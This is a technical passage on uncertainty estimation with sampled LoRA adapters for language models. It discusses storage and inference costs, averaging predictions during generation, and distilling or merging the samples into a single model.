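Adapters reduce the storage needed for multiple versions of a model. Hu and colleagues calculate that 100 adapted versions of GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, take up 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for 100 full copies. An adapter like the one Onal and colleagues used is about 18 megabytes. Each of the Llama 3 samples is about 870 megabytes at 4 bytes per weight, so ten take up 8.7 gigabytes.

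Running ten samples of an adapter takes ten passes through the whole model, because an adapter affects every layer. Samplawski and colleagues found that all the methods that sample whole networks were much slower than a single adapter, although they used about the same memory because they ran the samples one after another. The Llama 3 samples differ only in the last of 32 blocks, so software that reuses the shared computation could run ten of them with about 1.3 times the compute of one pass.

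Generating text with sampled weights requires averaging the samples' predictions at every token. Sommer and Rügamer consider the benefit unclear, because a sentence can have many equally good continuations and more data would not change that. They expect sampling to be more useful when a language model is used as a classifier, as in medical triage.

Distillation would replace the samples with one model. For an adapter, this would mean training a single new pair (A, B) to reproduce the samples' averaged probabilities and then adding BA to W₀. Sommer and Rügamer call for more research on this step and note that the best way to compress the samples depends on their use, since estimating an average prediction takes fewer samples than accurately estimating the probability of a rare outcome.

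Existing methods produce a single model more simply. Coscia and colleagues add noise to the LoRA matrix A during training, and a small network sets the scale of the noise from the input. At prediction time the user can drop the noise and merge the mean adapter into the pretrained weights. The model then runs as fast as ordinary LoRA but gives no estimate of uncertainty from sampling. SWA also produces a single merged model, but in the experiments of Onal and colleagues it kept the accuracy gain from sampling without the lower log loss.

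A student distilled from the averaged probabilities would lose the disagreement between the samples, even if it matched the average exactly. In the Llama 3 experiment, such a student would detect Samoan with an AUROC of 0.90, the score for entropy, rather than the 0.95 that required all ten networks.
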